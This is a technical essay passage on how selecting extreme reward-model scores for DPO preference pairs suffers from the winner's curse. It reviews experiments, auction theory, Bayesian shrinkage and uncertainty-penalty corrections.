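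The authors interpret that low loss as a sign of overfitting, which usually means that a model has memorized its training data. But each run lasted only one epoch, so the loss on each new batch measured performance on pairs the model hadn't yet trained on. A low loss therefore shows that the model had learned something that worked on new extreme pairs, though what it learned may have been too easy to be of much use.

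That suggests a third explanation, which is that the worst of 400 responses may be too poor to teach the model anything useful. Suppose that 2% of a model's responses are obviously broken, for example because they repeat a phrase or stop in mid-sentence. The worst response would be broken for about 10% of prompts at n = 5, 33% at n = 20, 70% at n = 60 and 98% at n = 200. At large n, most pairs would then teach the model to avoid a fault it rarely has, and would teach it little about what separates a good answer from an ordinary one. A response near μ − 2σ would usually be intact but weak, which makes it a more useful contrast.

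The 2% is invented, but the example reproduces several of the findings. The decline occurs between n = 20 and n = 200, extreme pairs are easy to learn, and the damage is confined to the rejected side. The example also overlaps with saturation, since a model would quickly learn to separate a pair that contains a broken response. Low connectivity, in Pukdee and colleagues' sense, may also contribute, because best-versus-worst pairs contain few comparisons among middling responses.

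Neither AlpacaEval nor ArmoRM's scores can show whether the rejected responses at n = 400 were actually terrible or ArmoRM just scored them too low. AlpacaEval measures the finished model rather than the training pairs, and ArmoRM's scores are the ones that may be wrong.

### Experiments in which wider gaps won

Other studies found that more extreme pairs were better. Most used few samples, so even their widest gaps were narrow compared with those in Xiao and colleagues' experiment.

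In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) made four images per prompt, scored them with a reward model called ImageReward, and trained image generators with DPO on different selections from the six possible pairs. Training on the pair with the widest score gap gave the fastest and largest improvement, followed by training on all six pairs, then on the pair with the narrowest gap. The text doesn't name the performance measure. If it was ImageReward, the result shows how well the models learned to raise that score, not how much their images improved.

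The widest gap among four normally distributed scores averages only 2.1σ, slightly less than the gap for best-versus-worst pairs at n = 5. The two images in the narrowest pair have nearly equal scores, so the pair's label is often little better than random. The result agrees with the lower part of Xiao and colleagues' range, where a wider gap mainly removes wrong labels, but it is not evidence about gaps of 5σ or 6σ.

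*West-of-N* (2024) is harder to reconcile, because performance kept improving as Pace and colleagues went up to 64 samples per prompt, which gives an expected gap of about 4.7σ. They trained reward models to judge summaries of Reddit posts, starting from a base model trained on half of the available human preferences and then adding pairs that a separate ranking model had selected.

| Training data | Accuracy on human preferences | Win rate of best-of-64 |
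|---|---|---|
| Human preferences only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| plus ordinary pairs (n = 2) | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| plus best-versus-random pairs | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| plus best-versus-worst pairs | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The last column shows how often the new reward model's top-scoring summary out of 64 beat a single sample, according to a separately trained judge. GPT-4 also agreed with the labels more often as n grew. Pace and colleagues saw no sign of over-optimization up to n = 64.

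Here, pairing the best response with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random one, while Xiao and colleagues found the average response a better choice than the worst. This may be because the experiments here trained reward models and theirs trained language models. A reward model has to recognize terrible responses, because reinforcement learning can produce them, so a pair with an obviously broken response is useful for training it. A language model that almost never writes such a response gains little from making it rarer. The reward models also trained on an equal share of human comparisons, which could teach them the finer distinctions that extreme pairs leave out.

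The new reward model picked better summaries when it was trained without the pairs whose responses the language model was least likely to write. Rare responses, on the chosen or rejected side, were apparently less useful even for training a reward model.

The 1 − 2ε guarantee on label accuracy in *West-of-N* doesn't show whether a larger n is safe, because it exceeds 50% only if the ranking model's error is below 0.25 on every possible pair. Pace and colleagues' ranking model agreed with people on 72.5% of test pairs, but that average doesn't limit the error on any particular pair. A model with that accuracy could still be confidently wrong about one unusual kind of response, and choosing the most confident pair from a large sample would tend to select such responses.

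### Experiments in which narrower gaps did as well

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend training on pairs with a small implicit reward gap rather than on extreme pairs. From four existing preference datasets, they kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gap. Models trained with DPO on these pairs had win rates 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than those of models trained on a random 10%. On two of the datasets, they also beat models trained on all the pairs by at least a point.

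They calculated the gap using a separate language model that had already been through DPO, not a reward model's scores. For each response, they took the log ratio of its probability under that model to its probability under the model's earlier version, then subtracted the rejected response's log ratio from the chosen one's. People or automated judges had already labeled the pairs, so the gap did not affect which response was labeled better.

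The source of the labels explains most of the apparent conflict with Xiao and colleagues. When a reward model both labels the pairs and measures the gap, a narrow gap means the label is unreliable. But if the label came from elsewhere, a narrow gap in a second model's scores means the pair is hard for that model to rank, and the label may still be right.

Some of the hardest pairs are hard because their labels are wrong, though. Qi and colleagues rank the gaps by signed value, so they first keep pairs in which the second model prefers the rejected response. On SHP, a dataset of 385,000 human preferences, reward models trained on the lowest 10% reached 70.6% accuracy on a standard test, slightly more than with the full data. With the lowest 5%, accuracy dropped to 62.8%, probably because many of those labels are wrong. A shortage of data seems an unlikely cause, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000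 pairs, and 7,700 pairs were enough to reach 75.9% with another dataset.

Qi and colleagues justify choosing pairs with small gaps by noting that DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model in training hasn't yet separated. But they measured the gap with a different model, so their gap doesn't set these weights. Their argument has the same weakness as the saturation argument, although it leads to the opposite advice.

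#### A margin sweep

Tsai and colleagues directly varied the minimum gap between the ratings of the chosen and rejected responses. They ran the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in 2024 and published them in 2026. For each prompt, GPT-4o rated five of Llama's responses and one of its own on a scale from 0 to 6. A response rated 5 or 6 could be the chosen one, and any response rated lower by at least the minimum gap could be the rejected one. The researchers ran three rounds of sampling and training for each minimum gap.

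| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average rating of rejected responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.60% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.72% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 38.99% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.38% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.13% |

The win rates span only 2.4 points. For a single evaluation on these 805 questions, the standard error of the unadjusted win rate can be as large as 1.9 points, and each setting had one run. The sweep therefore gives no reason to prefer any of the five gaps. The gap could still make a difference, because the number of pairs fell by a factor of 82 between the first row and the last, which may have hidden a benefit from training on pairs with wider gaps.

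Very poor rejected responses did no visible harm here, even at an average rating of 0.92. That seems to contradict the idea that such responses teach nothing, but they came from a small pool, and how often the model makes a mistake may matter more than how bad the mistake is. The model writes a response that turns up among five samples fairly often on that prompt, while it may hardly ever write the worst of 400 again.

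#### Gaps relative to other differences

A third approach compares the score gap with how much the two responses differ overall. Huang and Goyal call their measure the distance-calibrated reward margin, or DCRM:

DCRM = [ σ(s_c − s_r) − ½ ] / (d_edit + d_prob + 1)

The numerator rises with the score gap. In the denominator, d_edit is the number of tokens that must change to turn one response into the other, and d_prob is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the starting model. The measure is high when two similar responses receive different scores. The reasoning is that the model might learn any difference between the responses, so a pair should have few differences that don't contribute to quality.

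Across the datasets they trained on, Huang and Goyal found a correlation of 0.59 between average DCRM and the gain in win rate, compared with 0.43 for the score gap alone. Some of the datasets used responses from other models, so part of the correlation reflects where the responses came from and not how the pairs were selected.

They also compared two ways of choosing a pair from the same five responses, which is a fairer test. Choosing the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the one with the widest gap raised the win rate of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 22.8% to 24.8% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 27.0% to 28.1%. Llama-2-7B-Chat stayed at 22.4%. The gains were larger, 1.9 to 3.8 points, when all three models trained on responses from Mistral-7B instead of their own.

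For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's own responses, the new pairs gave up 15% of the score gap but had an 18% smaller edit distance and a 47% smaller difference in log-probability. The score gap was still needed. When Huang and Goyal dropped it from the formula and chose the most similar responses, Llama-2-7B-Chat reached only 14.8%, barely above the 12.6% it scored before this training.

DCRM might reduce the winner's curse, since two similar texts have fewer irrelevant differences for the reward model to overrate, but the evidence is thin. GPT-4o-mini named the three most prominent differences within each of 200 pairs, and the share of these differences that were relevant and favoured the chosen response rose from 43.3% to 44.8% for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A change that small could be sampling error. DCRM would also penalize a very rare rejected response through d_prob, so its gains could equally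 come from avoiding responses that are too unusual to be useful.

### Extremes of a score that checks the answer

Choosing extremes carries less risk in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A developer can have the model write n answers, called rollouts, and train on only m of them to save computing. Max-variance down-sampling keeps the set of m rollouts whose rewards have the highest variance.

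The selection with the highest variance always consists of some of the highest rewards and some of the lowest. If a selection included a middling reward but left out both a higher and a lower one, at least one of those two would be further from the average of the other selected rewards, so swapping it in would raise the variance. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the variance is highest with half of each.

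A right-or-wrong reward has no tail of extreme scores to select from. Every right answer scores 1, so the highest reward is the same among 200 answers as among 5. A larger n makes the sample more likely to contain both right and wrong answers, but it doesn't favour answers that the checker overrates by larger amounts.

The checker can still be wrong. If 1% of the answers to a hard problem are right and the checker also passes 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the answers with a reward of 1 are wrong. That share depends on how hard the problem is and how good the checker is, and it doesn't change with n.

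Chen and colleagues tested something close to this in the image study. They trained Wan2.1, a video and image generator, to draw the right number of objects, and used an object detector to count them. They trained on every image in each group, not just the extremes, and weighted each image by how many standard deviations its score lay above or below the group's average. Results improved consistently as group size increased from 8 to 64 images, over five repeated runs. In their earlier comparison with ImageReward, the same weighting also beat training on only the pairs with the widest gaps.

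More samples helped in that experiment, where the score measured something close to what the researchers wanted and the middling images were still used. Either difference from Xiao and colleagues' set-up could be the reason. The detector wasn't a fully independent check, because the researchers trained with smaller versions of the detector they used for the final count.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

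Deciding between the explanations requires knowing the true quality of every response. An experimenter can do this by using a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues did, and defining true quality as its score. The experimenter would sample 400 responses to each prompt once, score them with the gold model to get q, and create proxy scores by adding errors of a chosen size to q. Every condition could then use the same pool of responses.

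The experiment would vary reliability and extremity separately. It would use reliabilities of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, five values of n from 5 to 400, and three runs of each combination. That makes 60 training runs, fewer than the 84 that Xiao and colleagues did with 200 samples. Each run would use the same prompts, one pair per prompt and the same number of training steps, which avoids the main problem with the margin sweep. The experiment would measure the trained model's average gold score on several thousand new prompts, which is more precise than 805 win-or-lose comparisons.

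The experiments should also vary the kind of error in the reward model's scores. Independent random errors ought to do little damage at large n, because they mostly cancel in training and wrong labels become rare. At the same reliability, errors correlated with response length ought to do more damage as n grows. A third version would give very low scores to a small fraction of good responses, the form of the winner's curse that best fits the existing results.

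Three comparisons would then distinguish the explanations:

| Explanation | Selecting by the gold score itself | μ + 2σ with minimum, against maximum with μ − 2σ | Keeping the weight of separated pairs high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy error in the lowest scores | Decline disappears | Equal under the gold score | Little change |
| Saturation | Decline remains | About equal | Decline shrinks |
| Rejected responses too poor or rare | Decline remains | Pairs with the minimum do worse | Little change |

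For the last column, the experimenter could lower β so the margin grows more slowly as the model separates a pair. A simpler check would be to record the average weight, σ(−m), during training. If the weight stays near ½ at n = 400, saturation can't be the cause.

A gold reward model may judge very bad responses differently than a person would. To address this, a smaller study on the original data could have people grade a few hundred of the lowest-scored responses from pools of 400, alongside responses from near μ − 2σ, without seeing the scores. If the lowest-scored responses were no worse, ArmoRM's errors would be the likely cause of the problem. If they were much worse, correcting the scores wouldn't fix it, and a developer would do better to pick a different rejected response.

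## Discounting the scores, as in auction bids and Bayesian shrinkage

Bidders in auctions protect themselves from the winner's curse by bidding less than they think an item is worth. Statisticians similarly shrink high estimates towards an average. A developer could discount a reward model's scores in the same way. But if every response to a prompt gets the same discount, the same two responses still have the highest and lowest scores, so DPO trains on the same pair.

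### Oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico

Ed Capen, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell of the oil company Atlantic Richfield introduced the term "winner's curse" in a 1971 paper, *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*. Capen later told AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, that the work grew out of a government sale in the Gulf of Mexico in the early 1960s, where the company's predecessor won nearly every lease it bid on. It had overbid, and paying for the leases strained its budget for a couple of years.

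Before the next sale, several departments reduced the company's estimates without telling one another. The geologists lowered the chance of finding oil, the geophysicists shrank the targets, and Campbell took off about another 30%. The bids were so low that the company won nothing.

Campbell and Clapp then simulated the bidding 20,000 times to work out a single discount. Their rule was to bid about 30% of a lease's estimated value, depending on the competition and the uncertainty. The company used the method for more than 30 years, and Capen recalled that it saved about $300 million in one sale.

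Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988) reviews the evidence that other companies overpaid too. In a 1969 sale of Alaskan leases, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. The winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77% of the tracts. These gaps don't prove that the winners overpaid, but Thaler also describes a study of 18 firms and consortiums in the Gulf. It estimated how much each would have earned if it had multiplied all its bids by a constant while its rivals' bids stayed the same. For 12 of the 18, the most profitable constant was below 1, and the median was 0.68.

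Bids for the same lease still differ widely. Walls, in *Winner's curse*, found that since 2010 the winners of contested deep-water leases in the central Gulf had bid on average slightly more than double the next-highest bid.

### The value of a lease to the firm that wins it

Robert Wilson developed the theory of such auctions in the 1960s. In his model, a lease is worth the same to every bidder, but each has only a private estimate of its value. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), in *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats*, explains that winning is bad news because it means every rival's estimate was lower. A bidder should therefore value the lease on the assumption that its own estimate is the highest.

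Suppose a lease is worth $100 million and five firms estimate its value with normal errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of $20 million. The highest of the five estimates averages $123 million, since κ_5 is 1.16. If every firm bid its full estimate, the winner would lose $23 million on average.

To avoid this, a firm with no other information about the lease should subtract κ_n times the standard deviation of the errors from its estimate. For a firm whose estimate is $100 million, the expected value of the lease if it wins is:

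| Bidders | Errors of $20 million | Errors of $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $89 million | $77 million |
| 5 | $77 million | $53 million |
| 50 | $55 million | $10 million |

The discount grows with the number of bidders and the size of the errors in their estimates. The discounted bids are break-even prices, so a firm that pays what it bids has to bid even less to expect a profit.

Thaler points out that extra rivals give a bidder a reason to bid more, since winning takes a higher offer, and a reason to bid less, since the winner is more likely to have overestimated the value. In experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin, groups of three to five bidders usually made a profit. Groups of six or seven bid more aggressively and lost an average of $0.88 per auction, although optimal bidding would have earned them $4.68. Oil companies may have done better. *Uncertainty, Experience and the “Winner's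 Curse” in OCS Lease Bidding* found that individual firms bid less when more of them competed for a highly uncertain tract, but found no such pattern in a sale where the firms already had experience with closely related tracts.

In *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, Milgrom and Weber (1982) extended the theory to items that are worth more to some bidders than to others. In one of the auctions they analyze, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A small change in a firm's bid then affects the result only if its strongest rival bid almost the same amount. Each firm should therefore bid what the item would be worth to it if the highest rival estimate equalled its own. This amount rises with the firm's estimate, so the firm with the highest estimate still wins after everyone has discounted.

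### The optimizer's curse

The same disappointment can occur without rivals. A company that estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate will, on average, get less than it expected. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. Their simplest example has three options that are all worth zero, with independent estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision maker overestimates the chosen option by 0.85 on average.

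They also considered options with different true values. The paper's figures for this case were too low because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put right:

| Difference between neighbouring true values | Expected overestimate, as first published | Expected overestimate, corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
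| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |

When the true values are 2 apart, the decision maker picks the best option 92% of the time but still overestimates its value by 0.21. Similarly, a correctly labeled pair can have a lot of error in its score gap.

The 2006 paper's Bayesian remedy is to replace each estimate with its posterior mean, the shrunken value derived earlier for normal scores. If the options' true values also have a standard deviation of 1, reliability is 0.5 and the highest of three estimates averages 1.20. Shrinking that by half gives 0.60, the chosen option's average true value.

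The remedy depends on knowing how much to shrink the estimates. If all three options are worth zero but the decision maker assumes a reliability of 0.5, the highest estimate falls only from 0.85 to 0.42, so half of the disappointment remains. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the estimates for all the options to help set the average and the amount of shrinkage. But as with reward model scores, the spread of the estimates alone isn't enough to determine their reliability.

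### Responses as bidders

In preference data, the n responses to a prompt correspond to the bidders, the proxy scores to the bidders' estimates, and the chosen response to the winner. The number of responses affects the top score in the same way that the number of bidders affects the highest estimate.

In an auction, however, all the bidders estimate the value of the same lease, so low estimates from rivals are evidence that the lease is worth less. Each response has its own quality, so in the normal model the discount for a given score doesn't depend on how many other responses there were.

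A developer who shrinks the top score and then subtracts more for the number of samples discounts twice, as the oil company's departments did. In the earlier worked example, the highest of five scores averages 1.64 above the prompt's average, and its expected error is 0.82. Shrinking by half correctly leaves 0.82. Subtracting another 0.82 for selection would leave zero, implying that the chosen response was no better than average.

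A firm also pays more when its estimate is too high, so discounting the estimate saves it money even if it would have won the lease anyway. In ordinary DPO, discounting the scores makes no difference unless it changes which response ranks highest or lowest.

### A common discount leaves the pairs unchanged

If the developer replaces every score s for a prompt with g(s), where g is any strictly increasing function, the responses stay in the same order. The highest- and lowest-scored responses are therefore the same, so the DPO loss and the trained model don't change.

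The same responses remain highest and lowest after subtracting a fixed amount, multiplying positive scores by 0.3 as in the oil company's rule, or shrinking towards the prompt's average with any reliability above zero. The discount can differ from prompt to prompt, because best-versus-worst selection compares only responses to the same prompt. Shrinkage wouldn't affect Xiao and colleagues' better-performing recipe either. It reduces every score's distance from the target of μ − 2σ by the same proportion, so the same response remains closest.

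Auctions work the same way when every bidder discounts by the same rule. In Milgrom and Weber's model, all the firms bid less than they would if they ignored the curse, but the same firm wins. Discounting changes the winner only when some firms discount more than others. The company's early Atlantic bids won nothing because its rivals hadn't made the same reductions.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, draw a related distinction between two errors that arise when a company tests several versions of a product and adopts the one with the best result. Suppose version A has an estimated value of 12 and a true value of 9, while version B has an estimated value of 11 and a true value of 10. The company picks A, and its estimate of 12 is 3 higher than A's true value and 2 higher than the true value of B, the best version. The difference, 1, is the regret, which is the value the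 company loses by not picking B.

A correction can make the estimate of A more accurate without reducing the regret, because regret depends only on which version the company picks. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the best way to correct the estimate depended on how different the versions were. To minimize regret, they recommend using the uncorrected averages whenever the versions differ. When all the versions are equally good, the choice doesn't matter. Their tests assume equally noisy results for every version, so the tests don't rule out a gain from discounting less reliable scores more heavily.

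### Uses of the score that do change

A common discount still matters when a developer uses the size of the scores for something other than ranking responses to one prompt.

One such use is a minimum score gap. If reliability is 0.5 for every prompt, requiring a gap of 4 before shrinkage keeps the same pairs as requiring a gap of 2 afterwards, so the developer could move the threshold instead of shrinking the scores. Shrinkage improves the filter only if reliability differs between prompts. Suppose two pairs both have a raw gap of 4 and the scores for both prompts have a variance of 2, but reliability is 0.8 for one prompt and 0.2 for the other. The expected true gaps are 3.2 and 0.8, and the chances of a wrong label are about 0.003% and 16%. A threshold of 2 on the shrunken gap would keep the first pair and drop the second.

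Shrinkage works better here than subtracting the average error from every gap. In the worked example at n = 5, that average is 1.64, so subtracting it would turn a score gap of 1 into −0.64, which would imply that the pair's label is probably wrong. The correct expected gap is 0.5, and the label is still more likely right than wrong.

The size of the gap also matters in versions of DPO that include it in the loss. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* requires a larger margin between the two responses when their scores differ more. If the offset equals the score gap, an average pair at n = 5 has an offset of 3.29. The pair's weight starts at 0.96 and falls to one-half only when the model's own margin reaches 3.29. Half of that target is error, and shrinking the gap lowers the target to 1.64 and the starting weight to 0.84.

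Developers may also compare scores across prompts to decide which prompts to keep. A reward model's scores often have no common zero across prompts, but an LLM judge's grades are at least meant to share a scale. Suppose the judge's grades average 5 on one prompt, where the top response gets 9 and reliability is 0.3. On another prompt, the average is 6, the top grade is 8 and reliability is 0.7. Shrinking each top grade toward its prompt's average gives 6.2 and 7.4, so the chosen response on the second prompt now seems better.

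Finally, discounting makes reports of progress more accurate. In the worked example, increasing n from 5 to 200 raises the average score of the chosen responses by 2.24 but their true quality by only 1.12, so a developer who reported the raw scores would claim twice the real improvement.

### Discounts that differ between responses

A discount can improve the pairs themselves if the reward model is less accurate on some responses than on others. Suppose true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on one kind of response and 2 on another, and there are two responses of each kind. The scores' reliability is then 0.8 for the first kind and 0.2 for the second.

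| Response | Score | Standard deviation of error | Expected true quality | Score minus one standard deviation | Score plus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| C | −2 | 0.5 | −1.6 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| D | −3 | 2 | −0.6 | −5 | −1 |

If we select by raw score, we pair A with D. Their score gap is 6, but their expected true gap is only 1.2, and the label has a 17% chance of being wrong. If we select by expected true quality, we pair B with C instead. Their score gap is smaller, at 4, but their expected true gap is 3.2, and the label is almost certainly right.

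Pessimism, a common way to make such discounts, lowers each score according to its uncertainty, for example by subtracting one standard deviation of the error. That correctly makes B the chosen response instead of A, but it also lowers D from −3 to −5, so D remains the rejected response. The expected true gap between B and D is 2.2, which is better than 1.2 but worse than 3.2.

The rejected response needs the opposite adjustment because a very low score is probably too low. Adding a standard deviation to each score before picking the lowest makes C the rejected response. The counterpart in auctions is bidding for construction contracts, where the lowest bid wins and the winner has probably underestimated the cost, so a careful builder raises its estimate before bidding. *On Competitive Bidding* also supports the observation that oil companies tend to lose the tracts they undervalue.

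Oil auctions provide some evidence that less reliable estimates need larger discounts. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes work by Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter on firms that already owned a neighbouring tract and so knew more about the one for sale. These firms made a profit on average, while the others only broke even. The less informed firms lost money when no neighbour bid, because the lack of a bid was a bad sign about the tract's value.

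Raising low scores because they are uncertain is right only if responses with uncertain scores are, on average, as good as the others. In the earlier example with two types of response, the type with the larger errors was always worse, so a developer who could recognize the types should always reject it, however uncertain its scores. The same may be true of real responses if those with uncertain scores are often broken or off topic. The developer would then need to shrink the scores of these responses towards a lower average, which requires independent evidence of how good the responses are.

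### Disagreement among reward models

Developers rarely know how large the error is for a particular response, but they can train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, compare three ways to combine the scores: taking their mean, taking the lowest one, and subtracting a multiple of their variance from the mean. They show that all three approximate or are limiting cases of the same formula:

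effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r / β)]

E is the expected value over the possible rewards r for one response. The constant β controls how pessimistic the result is. The result approaches the mean reward as β grows and the lowest possible reward as β approaches zero. If the possible rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is exactly μ − σ²/(2β).

Suppose four of five reward models give a response a score of 8 and the fifth gives it 2. All five give a second response a score of 6.

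| Rule | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.8 | 6 |
| Variance penalty, β = 5 | 6.1 | 6 |
| Variance penalty, β = 1 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Variance penalty, β = 0.5 | −0.4 | 6 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 6 |

The first response wins under a mild penalty and loses under a stronger one. Which result is right depends on whether the fifth model's low score reflects a real fault or an error by the model. With β = 0.5, the variance penalty gives the first response a lower score than any of the five models gave it. The full formula would give 2.8. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because they contain too little information for finer corrections.

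Even the variance is hard to estimate from a few models. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of the estimate at about 71% with five models. By the same formula, reducing it to 20% would take 51. Selection makes this worse and subjects the penalized scores to the winner's curse too, because the response with the highest penalized score among 200 is likely to be one whose variance was underestimated by chance.

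Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β to the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. But their formula describes the reward a model should optimize during training and isn't a rule for choosing which responses to put in a pair. With the β of 0.01 used in the earlier DPO calculations, a standard deviation of only 0.3 among the reward models would lower a response's score by 4.5 points. When building pairs, a developer would do better to choose the penalty by checking the selected responses against human judgments.

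The paper also derives an optimistic version, which becomes μ + σ² / 2β for normal rewards. This version isn't meant for rejected responses, but it raises their scores, which is the correction they need. The paper is theoretical and tests none of these rules. It also stresses that the variance is useful only if it reflects how wrong the scores are likely to be. Standard reward model training makes this less likely because it gives narrow and overwhelming preferences the same label.

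### Penalties for unusual responses

Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty with a single reward model, using a method they call caution. They train a small second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's prediction error is larger for text unlike its training data, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward model's score. Best-of-n sampling then selects the response with the highest reduced score.

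They tested the method on responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored by the open reward model OASST. The table shows the accuracy of the selected answers at n = 512. "Penalty alone" means they ignored the reward model's score and picked the most typical response. They had trained the second network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
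|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests, but picking the most typical response did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two. At n = 512, this reward model's top scores were so unreliable that ignoring them often worked best. The results support avoiding unusual responses more than they support any particular way of correcting the scores.

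On GSM8K, the reward model alone reached 79.3% at its best n, compared with 82.6% for the reward model with the penalty at its best n. The penalty would therefore add about 3 points for a developer who chose n well, compared with 10 points at n = 512. The gain could be even smaller with five samples per prompt, because there are fewer unusual responses to avoid.

Accuracy depended on which features the second network learned to reproduce. With the features of a random network, the best accuracy at n = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution, which used the reward model's features, in the same experiment. Unusual text is apparently a better warning sign when it is unusual in ways that affect the reward model's features.

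Best-of-n uses only the top response, but a preference pair also needs a rejected one. If a developer used the same reduced scores to pick it, the penalty would lower the scores of unusual responses, and more of them would be chosen as rejected responses. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that this could hurt training, since their models improved when the rejected response was less extreme. Adding the penalty to the scores instead of subtracting it, when picking the rejected response, would favour typical responses. That could help whether the lowest-scored responses are better than their scores suggest or just too rare for the model to learn much from them.

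### Uncertainty in the DPO loss

Houliston and colleagues leave the pairs as they are and put the uncertainty into the loss. They start with the pessimistic reward, r − u, where u is the uncertainty of a response's score, and follow the usual derivation of DPO. The weight of a pair changes from σ(−m) to:

σ(−m − (u_c − u_r))

Here u_c and u_r are the uncertainties of the chosen and rejected responses. An uncertain chosen response lowers the pair's weight, so the model learns less from it. An uncertain rejected response raises the weight, so the model moves further away from it. If both are equally uncertain, the two effects cancel.

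Houliston and colleagues recognize the cancellation as a problem. They also derive a version that adds the two uncertainties instead of subtracting one from the other. These are the weights at the start of training, when m is 0:

| u_c | u_r | Weight with the difference | Weight with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

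Best-versus-worst selection favours uncertain responses at both ends, so the last row matters most. Using the difference gives the pairs in that row the same weight as pairs with no uncertainty, while using the sum almost removes them. Using the sum is also equivalent to lowering the chosen response's score and raising the rejected one's, which is the adjustment needed to correct for the winner's curse.

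Houliston and colleagues consider the extra push away from an uncertain rejected response desirable. This makes sense if the aim is to keep the model from writing text of unknown quality, but less sense if the response was rejected because of an error in its score, since the model would then learn most from the least reliable labels.

Their preferred method multiplies each response's log ratio in the loss by exp(u/τ), where τ is a constant, so that the two uncertainties can't cancel. A smaller change in an uncertain response's probability is then enough to reach the same loss. At the first step, however, both log ratios are zero, so every pair has a weight of one-half. The paper's gradient formula multiplies the push on each response by the same exp(u/τ), so an uncertain chosen response initially gets a stronger push than a certain one. The method limits changes to uncertain responses only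 later in training, which could matter in a run that lasts a single epoch.

They tested these methods on GPT2 Medium, a small early language model, using Anthropic's dataset of human preferences and an ensemble to estimate uncertainty. They report that the methods outperformed ordinary DPO both overall and on prompts whose responses had uncertain scores. But people had labeled the pairs in that dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how well the methods work on pairs selected for their extreme scores.

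### Confident errors

All of these methods need a sign that a score might be wrong, and there may be none when a reward model overrates long answers or bulleted lists. Other reward models trained on similar preferences may overrate the same answers by the same amount, so the models will disagree little. Long answers and lists are also common, so a method that looks for unusual text won't penalize them.

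These confident errors tend to be systematic, so DPO learns them. The errors that uncertainty penalties can detect more often partly cancel over many pairs. In the earlier length calculation, chosen responses at n = 5 were 70 tokens longer on average. If length is unrelated to true quality and reliability is 0.5, the scores' variance of 2 consists of 1 from true quality, 0.18 from length and 0.82 from random error.

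Suppose a correction removed all the random error. Length would then account for a larger share of the remaining variation in the score, and its correlation with the score would rise from 0.3 to 0.39. The average length difference would grow from 70 tokens to 91, and the true gap would grow from 1.64 to 2.14. Both increase by 30%, so the model would learn more about quality from the pairs and, in the same proportion, more about length.

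## Scoring the selected responses again

An uncertainty penalty can't catch an error that the uncertainty estimate doesn't reflect, but a second measurement sometimes can. If a developer picks a pair with one reward model and scores both responses again with another, errors peculiar to the first model are unlikely to recur, but errors that both models make will remain.

### Choosing with one measurement and judging with another

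Geneticists use this remedy when they search for variants linked to a disease. They scan many variants in one group of people, then measure the most promising ones again in a separate group, called a replication sample. The second estimates are usually smaller, because the luck that made a variant stand out in the first group doesn't carry over.

Hado van Hasselt brought the idea to reinforcement learning in 2010. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the value of each action, and it values a situation by the highest estimate among the actions available there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) explains that using the same estimates to select and evaluate an action favours overestimated actions. Van Hasselt's double estimator learns two sets of estimates from different experience, then uses one set to pick the action and the other to estimate its value.

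Suppose two actions are worth 0 and 1, and every estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The higher of two estimates averages 1.20, which is more than either action is worth. The double estimator uses the first set of estimates to choose an action and picks the better one 76% of the time. The second set's estimate of the chosen action averages 0.76.

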